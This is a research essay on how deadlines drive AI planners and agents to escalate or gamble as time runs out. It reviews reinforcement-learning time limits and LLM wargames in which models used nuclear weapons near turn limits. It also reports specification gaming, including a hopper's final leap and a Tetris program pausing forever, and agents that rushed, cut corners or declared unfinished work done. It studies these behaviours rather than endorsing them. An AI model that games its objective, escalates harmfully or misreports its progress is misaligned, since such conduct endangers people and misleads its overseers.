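A penalty may also fail because it exceeds what the planner can lose. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) modeled agents that must stop when their budget runs out and do not have to cover any losses beyond it. They proved that an agent with a small budget seeks risk when little time remains but is cautious when the horizon is long. Raising the penalty for a bad outcome does not help once the loss exceeds the budget, though rewarding a safe alternative may. A planner whose score cannot fall below zero is in the same situation on day 10, because it has earned nothing yet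 and a penalty cannot lower its score.

The paper includes a small test of language models from early 2025. Each model had $1 and could choose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models chose gold, which is correct for someone who never has to pay the debt. The expected final sum is $6.88 after starting with gold and $6.50 after starting with silver. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in the three-round game, as did the reasoning models when told to answer quickly. With ten rounds, all the models chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as a qualitative illustration. It suggests that a model may need to reason well to find this kind of gamble, so better planning would not by itself make a planner more careful.

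### When a planner is ahead of schedule

A deadline can also make a planner more cautious. In Browne's problem, an investor with a year left and a goal of $100 should hold about $199 in the stock when they have $50, $88 when they have $90, and $13 when they have $99. At $100, the investor should sell all the stock. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) likewise finds that extra risk brings less benefit as the goal gets closer.

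Krabichler and Wunsch illustrate this with past returns on American shares. Their investor starts with $100, wants $175 after four years, and may not borrow. In one period, the investor stayed in shares throughout and missed the goal. In another, the investor moved into the safe asset very late and only just reached the goal. In a third, the investor sold the shares as soon as interest on the safe asset would be enough to reach $175, and so avoided the 2022 fall in share prices.

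Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) define being behind more exactly in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*. Their bettor has to multiply a starting sum by a set amount within a fixed number of bets. The natural benchmark is the Kelly bet, the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. A bettor is behind when the growth needed per remaining bet is greater than the Kelly bet's average growth. They found conditions under which larger bets then give a better chance of success, and others under which a bettor who is ahead does better with smaller bets.

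On the island, the planner would be ahead if it saw signs that the target was about to leave. Suppose it sees ships being loaded and knows that, from day 8, pressure has a 0.25 probability of working each day. It would then strike only on day 10. If the probability were above 0.3, it would not strike at all. So if concessions tend to come late, as they did in the laboratory bargaining games, the example may exaggerate the case for striking, but only for a planner that expects late concessions.

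### When escalation comes earlier

The strikes fall on the last three days because a target that decides to leave is gone the same day. Suppose instead that it needs two more days to load its ships. It must then decide by day 8 to be gone by day 10, so day 8 becomes the planner's real deadline. The best plan is now five days of pressure followed by strikes on days 6, 7 and 8, and an official who expected trouble only on the last day would be watching too late. The chance of success falls to 72 percent and the risk of war rises to 21 percent, because the target has less time to give in to pressure.

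If the target has not decided to leave by the end of day 8, no action can earn the reward. Pressure and strikes are both worth 0 on days 9 and 10, so the objective gives the planner no reason to prefer the safer one.

The example also assumes that the target responds to pressure with fixed probabilities, but a real target can reason backward from the deadline too. If it knows the original plan and is still on the island on the morning of day 8, it has only a one-in-eight chance of holding the island in peace through day 10. If it is unwilling to leave early and would gain a lot by attacking first, it may attack on day 7. A planner that foresees this has a reason to strike on day 6, which gives the target a reason to attack on day 5. The same reasoning can continue until fighting breaks out on day 1 because both sides know when it would otherwise begin.

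This argument requires each side to be confident about what the other will do, and to gain enough from attacking first to give up the remaining chance of peace. A target that waits until day 8 faces a 35 percent risk of war, whereas attacking on day 7 makes war certain. If the target prefers the risk, the chain never begins. Rabe and Schewe extended their result to games in which one player tries to reach the goal and the other tries to prevent it, and found that both should turn greedy as time runs out. This is a reason to expect danger near the end when both sides plan well, but war could still come earlier if attacking first gives a large advantage.

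## Do trained agents change their behaviour as time runs out?

The island planner strikes late because it works backward through a problem with known probabilities. Most AI systems look a limited number of steps ahead or learn from experience, and a cut-off can affect them in other ways. Chess programmers encountered one of these effects more than fifty years ago.

### Pushing a loss out of sight

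A chess program usually cannot search to the end of a game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, mostly by counting pieces. Berliner (1973) called the resulting errors the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. A loss that happens just after the search stops does not affect the score, so the program favours any line of play that delays the loss past that point.

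A later version of the work, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program, playing White, searches three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If it retreats the bishop at once, the search reaches the move where a black pawn closes the trap, and the program scores the bishop as lost. If it first attacks a knight with a pawn, Black uses a move to capture that pawn. The bishop's retreat is then the third move, so the search ends before the trap closes, and the program scores the position as the loss of only a pawn. On its next turn the search detects the danger again, and the program would probably give up a rook for a less valuable bishop to delay the loss once more. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

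The standard defense is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until the position has settled, so that the program does not score it halfway through an exchange. The program in the example already did this, but its extra search considered only captures, and the pawn move that traps the bishop is not a capture. Some programmers also checked the preferred line two moves deeper, which exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but can miss slower ones. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon did not solve the problem, and that the extra search had to consider the same kinds of moves as the main one. In 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the effect an unresolved defect.

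Throwing pieces away is a mistake for the chess program, because it is supposed to win a game that continues after its search stops. It would stop doing this if it could search to the end of the game. The island planner already searches to the end of its problem. Its objective counts nothing after day 10, so its late strikes are correct under that objective, and a better search would only make it more likely to find them.

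### What agents learn when they can see the clock

Researchers often train an agent in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) compared agents that could see how much time was left with agents that could not.

Their simplest task, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1 point. State B is a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. In an episode of ten steps, a jump on the last step earns 1 point in total, a jump on the ninth earns 0, and a jump on the first loses 8. The trap's penalty never changes, but an agent that jumps on the last step avoids it because the episode ends. An agent with a clock can learn to stay for nine steps and then jump. An agent without one sees the same state A every time, so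 it can only jump with the same probability on each step. That would usually put it in the trap too early, so the best it can do is never jump.

The Queue of Cars task is closer to the island example. A car is stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and the agent earns 1 if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a collision, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. If we assume that nothing happens in the remaining 10 percent of overtaking attempts, the best action near the exit depends on the time left. With one slot to go and one step left, the car should overtake, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for waiting. With two steps left, it should wait first, which gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 chance of reaching the exit, compared with 0.8 +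 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first. Two slots from the exit, it should overtake if it has three steps left but wait if it has four. Pardo and colleagues report that the agent with a clock learned to adapt optimally to both time and distance. Agents without a clock settled on various inferior strategies, depending on the random seed used in training.

The best-known result involves the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent that could observe the remaining time learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues compared to a photo finish. The leap adds distance, and the fall comes too late to reduce its reward. The agent without this information did not learn to leap. In one version that gave later rewards full weight, it learned to stand still and collect the small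 bonus for staying upright.

An agent without a clock fails at these tasks because the same situation has different consequences at different times. Early in an episode, an upright hopper goes on to earn a lot of reward, but on the last step it earns almost nothing more. An agent that can't tell the two moments apart learns an average that is wrong for both. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole, the agent's estimate of future reward fell steadily as time passed if it had a clock, but stayed constant if it didn't.

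Agents without a clock sometimes did well because other information, such as the distance they had covered, indicated the time. Hiding the date from the island planner would probably not help either, since the planner could almost certainly work it out from the supply reports and diplomatic cables it reads.

### Counting what comes after the cut-off

If the hopper is supposed to keep hopping, the final leap is a bad habit that it learned from the length of its training episodes. Pardo and colleagues removed it with a method they called partial-episode bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means that an agent updates its estimate of one situation using its estimate of the next. In ordinary training, the agent treats the time limit as a real ending, so the last step is worth only its immediate reward:

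value of the last step = reward

With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent adds what it expects it could still have earned:

value of the last step = reward + γ × estimated value of the situation it has reached

Here γ is the discount factor. A hopper about to hit the ground has little future reward to add, whereas one that lands upright has a lot, so the agent no longer gains by leaping. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, an agent with this change hopped for at least a million steps (about two hours of simulated time).

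In a small grid task, the agent has three moves to reach a goal worth 20 or 50 points, and it loses 1 point per move. The agent with a clock goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the 50-point goal, even when that takes more than three moves. The first policy is correct if the task really ends after three moves, and the second is correct if it continues.

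On the island, the planner would have to add the estimated value of an occupation that further pressure might still end. The method only works if that estimate is reliable, and Pardo and colleagues recommend starting training from widely varied situations. A hopper is upright many times in every episode, so its agent often experiences what follows. But ten-day simulations never include a garrison that has endured eleven days of blockade unless some of them start with one.

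### Agents with time and token budgets

More recent work supports the finding that agents adapt to a time limit when their training includes it. *R2L* (2025) trained an agent to maximize its chance of crossing a network before time ran out. From one junction, the agent took a shorter and potentially riskier route when it had less than about 17 units of time left. With more time, it sometimes chose longer or safer paths. This is the same change of policy as in the Queue of Cars.

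*Engagement Process* (2026) tested agents that chose how long to think before acting, with slower thinking giving more accurate results. An agent trained in a simulation where thinking took no time chose the slowest option in over 93 percent of episodes, and it missed 79 percent of its deadlines when thinking did take time. An agent trained in a simulation where thinking took time chose the slowest option in 21 percent of episodes and missed no deadlines.

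Developers also train language models with limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), any answer longer than 8,192 tokens counted as wrong. This hard deadline made a small reasoning model 71 percent more efficient in its use of tokens, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points on the hardest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems. More than three quarters of the model's original answers to those problems had exceeded the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method called DAPO, which can ignore unfinished answers when updating the model, because an answer may have been going well when the limit cut it off. Like partial-episode bootstrapping, this avoids treating a cut-off as a failure, but it does not estimate what would have come next.

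No model under these token limits had a dangerous way to finish early. The limits changed how much the models wrote, which is weaker evidence about late escalation than the car or hopper examples.

Language models often handle deadlines badly. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when it was told only the total time, and in 32 percent when each message also stated how many seconds were left. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the models were much more willing to accept them with the countdown. When a limit on turns replaced the clock, they reached a deal in at least 98 percent of negotiations, so they were clearly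 able to negotiate. A vague reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown. Results varied widely between models, and some almost never reached a deal. Time pressure produced agreement here because accepting an offer was the fastest way to earn anything.

Language models sometimes rush longer tasks when they think they are near a limit. Researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave work unfinished when it believed it was close to the limit on how much text it could process (Fortune, 2025). Stopping too early is also common. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents could check their remaining time and money, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.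 In 71 percent of the 1,053 incomplete runs in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, the agent stopped with required work still open. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. In one experiment in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up a budget of 5 million tokens before the agent had finished, while another agent handed in a partial result with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

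A language model acting as a planner might therefore fail to strike on day 8 because it had lost track of the days or treated its task as finished. An official could mistake this for caution. With better timekeeping, the model would follow the calculated plan more closely, including its late strikes.

### The game that never ended

Without a deadline, an agent can instead put off losing indefinitely. In 2013 a programmer wrote software that learned to play Nintendo games from short recordings of a person playing. It looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise during play, such as the score, and searched for button presses that would make them rise further. It was terrible at Tetris, where the player has to fit falling blocks into complete rows. Each block it dropped earned a few points, so it stacked them quickly and carelessly and never completed a row. Just before the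 block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way.

The program had no rule about losing, though people often retell this as the story of a program that refused to lose. It compared possible futures by those numbers in memory, and a paused game probably scored better than one about to end. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing helped there because a good move still existed. In Tetris, waiting could not lead to a better move, but the objective didn't penalise waiting.

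A coercive planner with no deadline could behave like the Tetris program, which waits because it can postpone the end without penalty. If the planner's objective penalized a failed campaign but not delay, it could keep talks open indefinitely so that nobody ever recorded a failure. As Schelling warned, tomorrow would never come, and the target would keep the island. A deadline can encourage late strikes for the same reason the hopper leaps, which is that nothing after the end counts. Deleting the date from the island objective could replace those strikes with a permanent stalemate.

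### Is late escalation specification gaming?

The strike on day 8 seems to qualify as specification gaming, because it raises the planner's score while creating a risk of war that few governments would accept. Gaming does not require a bug; the hopper's leap, for example, uses ordinary simulated physics, but Pardo and colleagues say such a policy is not viable if the robot is supposed to keep moving.

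The argument against calling this gaming is that the planner solved the problem it was given. It did not falsify a report or tamper with the clock. Unlike a salesperson who records a colleague's sale as their own, a planner that clears the island with a strike has produced the result the objective specified. If the task really ends at step 300, the hopper's leap is good technique, like a sprinter's dive at the finish line. On this view the mistake, which programmers call misspecification, belongs to the author, who gave a war and a peaceful occupation the same score of 0. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyze a similar mismatch, in which a person cares about a longer period than the agent's objective covers. They trace the misalignment to the difference in horizons, and in one of their examples the agent stops taking the risky action once its horizon grows from 100 steps to 200.

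The label matters because it suggests a place to look for a remedy. People who call the behavior gaming will tend to see it as a fault in the planner, and will monitor the planner for tricks or train it to avoid the offending action. Monitoring for tricks would find nothing here, because the government itself put each strike on the list of options.

Forbidding late strikes could make matters worse. Suppose an official bans strikes on days 8, 9 and 10. From day 8 the planner can only apply pressure, which gives it a 27 percent chance of success. As before, it strikes whenever another try tomorrow is worth less than 0.5, so it now strikes on days 6 and 7. The overall chance of a timely withdrawal falls from 77 to 72 percent, and the risk of war rises from 17 to 18 percent. The ban effectively moves the planner's deadline three days earlier, so it strikes earlier too. A ban on all strikes would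 work, but then the government would have no use for a planner that can order them.

Someone who blames a misspecified objective will change it instead, by penalizing war properly or by counting what happens after day 10. This deals with the cause, but only if whoever writes the objective can put numbers on things that governments prefer to leave vague, such as how much worse a war would be than another month of occupation. The government may also really want the island back by day 10, even at a 17 percent risk of war. In that case the late strikes carry out its policy as intended, so they are not gaming or an error, and anyone who objects to them is objecting to the policy.

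Misspecification is the better description for a planner that receives only a score, because it has no other information about what its author wanted. It makes little sense to fault such a planner for ignoring the author's intentions. But if a language model had read government orders making clear that the cabinet would rather miss the date than start a war, and it struck on day 8 anyway because its success measure covered only withdrawal, it would be gaming the objective. Correcting the measure would still help, but the model's developers would also have to find out why it had followed the measure over the orders.

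## What do language models do when a simulated crisis has a known end?

A language model's choices in a crisis depend on more than a score. Its training data includes writing about ultimatums, nuclear strategy and game theory, and its developers have usually trained it to avoid violence. An official therefore cannot use the calculation that makes the island planner strike on day 8 to predict what a language model will do as a deadline approaches. Two experiments from 2026 tested this in simulated conflicts. A known end was associated with more violence in both, but escalation often came near the end in one, while most attacks came at the very start in the other.

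### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, with 450 for the first use of a battlefield nuclear weapon and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not these numbers.

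The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got five points ahead won by knockout. In 12 of the 21 games, the scenario also set a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when the turns ran out won. Payne calls the other nine games open-ended, although the players knew these would end within 40 turns.

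| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

(The win records leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behavior much. Its highest action per game had a median score of 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in deadline games, where it typically threatened the other side's cities or prepared to strike them. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude's median was about 850 in both, but its win rate fell from 100 percent in open-ended games to 33 percent in deadline games, mostly because GPT-5.2 lost all three of their open-ended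 games but won all three with a deadline.

Half of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and eleven of the twelve ended in a knockout, so most of the late endings were not just a result of time running out. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude when turn 15 began. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and that nuclear use was dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. It hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The island planner reaches the same conclusion on day 10, when a war can no longer lower its score.

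GPT-5.2's opponents rarely predicted its late escalation. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 threatened nuclear strikes on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, while Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was nearly four points ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout.

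An official who supervises a planner could make the same mistake. On the island, a planner that will never strike and one that will strike on the last three days behave identically for the first week, so a week without a strike is weak evidence about what the planner will do on the eighth day. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may not be restrained with one.

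Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override it. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint when it faced a deadline. It described its strikes as limited to military targets, and it never chose all-out nuclear war.

### What came with the deadlines

In Payne's tournament, four scenarios always had a deadline and three never did, so no crisis was run both with and without one. The prompts also differ in other ways that matter. In the First Strike scenario, each player learned that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the Regime Survival scenario, defeat meant the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders, and the prompt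 included an instruction to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. In the open-ended scenarios, players risked losing allies or global standing, which is serious but survivable.

A model that took these prompts literally would use more force in the deadline scenarios even without a stated date. GPT-5.2's explanations refer to both the time and the stakes. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary for general readers, quotes the model's justification of one escalation as "rational under existential stakes".

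Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the better explanation. The competition for minerals supports that view. It had a hard deadline but didn't threaten either state's existence, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one game and 725 in the other. Payne also briefly mentions early rounds of the First Strike scenario without an enforced deadline. GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds even though, according to the prompt, survival required striking first. A full set of paired games, identical except for the deadline, would be much better evidence than the tournament.

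The open-ended games, which count as having no deadline, still had a 40-turn maximum, and this also complicates the comparison. In one of them, Claude and GPT-5.2 reached turn 40, and Claude judged its own position catastrophic. It announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy major cities, which was one of the most abrupt last-turn escalations in the tournament. Claude won this game, as it did all of its open-ended games against other models.

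The deadlines also differed from the date in an ultimatum. The game stopped on turn 15 and someone counted the territory, so the experiment tests a date in the planner's objective. No player demanded that the other withdraw by then or face a penalty. A government that issues an ultimatum can decide to accept late compliance, but nothing could happen in the game after turn 15.

### Criticism of the nuclear games

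All three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament happened in deadline games, but only one began near the deadline, on turn 19 of 20. The other two began on turns 4 and 5 of 15-turn games, so the three wars are not strong evidence of late escalation.

Two of the three all-out wars were also accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave every action at or above the level of nuclear signaling a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on turn 4. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions more violent and that they occurred 46 times in 21 games. It also objects to treating GPT-5.2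 as willing to start an all-out war it had not chosen.

GPT-5.2's behavior still changed, although the objection is fair. Its highest actions in the eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1,000 and 1,000. Replacing the two accidental 1,000s with the 725 and 950 it chose lowers the median from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. Accidents may also have raised some of the other peaks.

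*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with the help of a language model, argues that the models were only following the rules of a game that offered no reward for making peace. The rules in Payne's appendix largely support this. Territory went to the side with the more aggressive action, so a concession lost territory and earned nothing. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing during the tournament. Of 285 conditional threats, only 27 percent led the opponent to reduce its level of force on the next turn. These figures are a poor guide to how often a real target would comply, because a target in this game had no good reason to comply.

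Nuclear destruction hardly affected the score either. Unless both sides launched all-out war on the same turn, it mainly deprived a side of forces it would need later, which didn't matter on the last turn. Falling likewise had no later consequences for the simulated hopper that threw itself forward at the end of each episode. But the open-ended games used the same scoring, so scoring alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 became so much more aggressive in the games with a known end.

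Other critics doubt that the results apply to real crises. Leo Keay, who uses language models to simulate wars over Taiwan and elsewhere, writes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. In Keay's simulations, which draw on military doctrine and past wargames, nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were rare. The models tended to turn to nuclear weapons when a conventional defeat in the region looked imminent, and both projects found models most dangerous when they were about to lose.

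War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The crisis was expected to escalate, but the states avoided war, and they did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. In both runs the players set their own goals, whereas Payne's players had to win territory. *When the world's at stake* also argues that such games produce data about language models and not about the people who fight wars, and Payne takes a similar view. But a government whose planner is a language model needs that data. Payne also describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

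### Eighty wars in eighty games

A second experiment avoids the problem of mismatched scenarios. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of the same model play a game in which each could attack or do nothing. Both sides chose at the same time, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for each side were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

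Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked. The models knew this in one version, while in the other they knew only that the number of periods was unknown. Since nothing else differed, any difference in the results comes from what the models knew about the end. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played each version 20 times.

All 80 games with a known end led to war, compared with 52 of the 80 games (65 percent) with an unknown end. Chupilkin's reported differences for each model imply that, with an unknown end, GPT-5 went to war in 95 percent of its games, Gemini in 90 percent, GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent and Sonnet in none. Sonnet, the most peaceful model, therefore changed the most and accounts for 20 of the 28 additional wars. The most cautious player in the nuclear games also changed the most.

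When the end was known, 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1, 18 began in periods 3 to 9, and only one began in period 10. Chupilkin concludes that the known end pulled conflict forward. That is true compared with players waiting until the last period to betray each other. But when the end was unknown, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1. Knowing the end raised the number of immediate wars from 51 to 60 and the number of later ones from 1 to 20. Most of the additional wars therefore began after period 1, in games that would otherwise have stayed peaceful.

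Several models explained their attacks by backward induction. Gemini worked back from period 10 and concluded that it should attack at once. The prompt doesn't give enough information to tell whether that follows, because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers and the rules don't specify whether the benefits of peace add up from one period to the next.

Suppose a player gets 5 for attacking alone, 4 for peace, 2 if both attack, and 0 for being attacked while waiting. In period 10, the last, each player should attack, because attacking earns 5 instead of 4 if the other waits and 2 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore get 2. If each player receives only one payoff for the whole game, keeping the peace in period 9 leads to that 2, while attacking in period 9 might earn 5. So both attack in period 9, and by the same argument in period 8, and so on back to period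 1.

If the payoffs add up, the answer changes. A player who waits in period 9 alongside a peaceful opponent earns 4 and then 2:

wait in period 9, attack in period 10: 4 + 2 = 6

attack in period 9: 5

Two players who trust each other should now keep the peace until period 10. Each would earn 9 × 4 + 2 = 38, compared with 2 if both attack at the start. An immediate attack makes sense only if a player expects the other to attack immediately, or if attacking alone earns much more than it does here.

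The confident conclusion that the game must unravel from the start comes from the better-known repeated prisoner's dilemma. There, too, each player gains by betraying the other, but a betrayal does not end the game, and the argument holds whatever the exact payoffs. Some of the models may have recalled that result without checking whether it applied. Sonnet, at least, recognized that the benefits of peace accumulate, because when the end was unknown it wrote that an attack would give up a continuing stream of good outcomes for a single better one. It still went to war in every game with a known end.

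Chupilkin classified the models' private reasoning by the phrases in it. Backward induction was the main argument in 27 percent of the entries when the end was known and in 1 percent when it was not. The models wrote these explanations on request, so they may not reveal what caused the choices, but the difference is consistent with the change in behavior.

In another version with an unknown end, the players could send each other public messages, and the share of games that ended in war fell to 42.5 percent. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. Chupilkin did not test messages in games with a known end, so it is unclear whether messages would have prevented any of the 80 wars.

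### Why escalation came late in one game and early in the other

The two experiments rewarded different things.

| | Nuclear crisis games | Attack-or-wait games |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on each turn | 30, from surrender to nuclear war | 2 |
| After an attack | The other side can usually respond | The game ends |
| Harm from being attacked first | Lost territory, which a side can win back | The worst outcome, with no chance to recover |
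| What decides the result at the limit | Territory held at that moment | Whether the peace has lasted |
| Can a side fall behind? | Yes | No |

Early in the nuclear games, a losing side had reason to wait, because it might still recover by less dangerous means and because escalating would give the opponent time to respond. Both reasons disappeared as the turn limit approached. The two sides moved at the same time, so an escalation on the last turn could not provoke a response. A player who was ahead had much less to gain from a gamble, just as investors with a fixed goal should take less risk when they are ahead of schedule.

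Neither side could fall behind in the attack-or-wait game, so neither ever needed a late gamble to catch up. Each side risked being attacked first, and waiting could not reduce that risk. Each therefore had a reason to attack before the other did, as on the island when both sides gain enough from attacking first.

Payne's own tournament contains both patterns. In the First Strike scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and the two all-out wars came on turns 4 and 5 of 15. The competition for minerals had no such advantage, only a count of territory after turn 15, and GPT-5.2 waited until turn 15 to use a nuclear weapon against Claude. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few games, and Claude began its First Strike game against Gemini with restraint and still won. But like the comparison between the experiments, it suggests that a known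 end makes violence more attractive and that the advantage of striking first helps determine when it happens.

A government that wants an island back starts at a disadvantage because the target already holds it. If the target cannot gain much by attacking first, the coercer's planner is in roughly the same position as GPT-5.2 on turn 15, and the last days before the deadline are the most dangerous. If the target could cripple the coercer's fleet in port, as Japan tried to do in 1941, the attack-or-wait game fits better, and an official should worry about the day the ultimatum is sent.

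### Calculating or recognizing

A model can react to a deadline without working out what the deadline implies. In June, Teo (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using a sharing game and Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 tokens but leaves the group 0.6 tokens better off. In the human experiment Teo used for comparison, average contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round over ten rounds.

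The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But its contributions stayed level or rose as the game went on, and even when Teo explicitly identified the last round, it gave its usual amount in all but one of the test settings. The smaller models behaved much the same whether or not the game had a known end.

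Teo describes this using level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. People often revise their expectations during a game. By contrast, according to Teo, the Qwen models identify the type of game, use the level of reasoning associated with it in their training, and keep that level to the end.

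This probably does not hold for much stronger models. Teo cites a larger benchmark by Affonso, with 25 models and 38 games, in which models do stop cooperating in the last round. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those in the Qwen study. In its explanation on turn 15, GPT-5.2 also refers to its exact position in the game. But the immediate attacks in Chupilkin's experiment came partly from strong models, and some of those models may have recognized a textbook problem and recalled its answer.

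The difference matters to anyone who sets a deadline, because a planner that calculates from the time left becomes dangerous as time runs out, and officials know when to watch it. If the planner only recognizes a game with an end, mentioning a date could make it more aggressive from day 1 or have no effect.

An experimenter could tell these apart by changing the length of the game. The island planner strikes when three days remain, so giving it 20 days instead of 10 would move its first strike from day 8 to day 18. There would be no reason to expect the same shift from a model that only recognized the type of game. Payne's limits ranged from 12 to 20 turns, but each limit was tied to a particular scenario, and Chupilkin used only one length.

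### When the model has to keep time

All of these games measure time in turns or rounds, so a model can easily track how much is left. Models handle real-time deadlines, which keep running while they write, much less well. In the hiring negotiations by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal 4 percent of the time when given only the total time, 32 percent with a countdown, and almost always with a turn limit.

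The odds that a model would accept an offer of a given value were over six times as high with the countdown as without it. Models without the countdown were therefore rejecting deals they would have accepted if they had known how little time was left.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether models could keep track of time when told to. Before each move, the model had to estimate how much time had passed and how much remained.

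| Model | Total time only | Told to estimate time left | Shown time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

(Percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.)

The instruction helped the first model more than a real countdown did, helped the second less, and did not help the third. Repeating the total time in every message had a small effect at best. In the main experiment, a countdown significantly improved results in only five of the ten model configurations. Some of the others were too slow to benefit. For example, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning generated about 2,500 thinking tokens before each message, so it ran out of time after a few turns.

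These negotiations involved no threats, and a second, harder scenario produced so few deals that it adds little evidence. But in the same study, a vague reminder to act with urgency produced more deals than an exact countdown, which shows that how an official presents a deadline can matter as much as the deadline itself. If a planner reacted to words in the same way, an order that stressed urgency on day 3 might cause behavior that the calculation predicts only for day 8. Hiring negotiations alone can't establish this, but testing it would take little effort.

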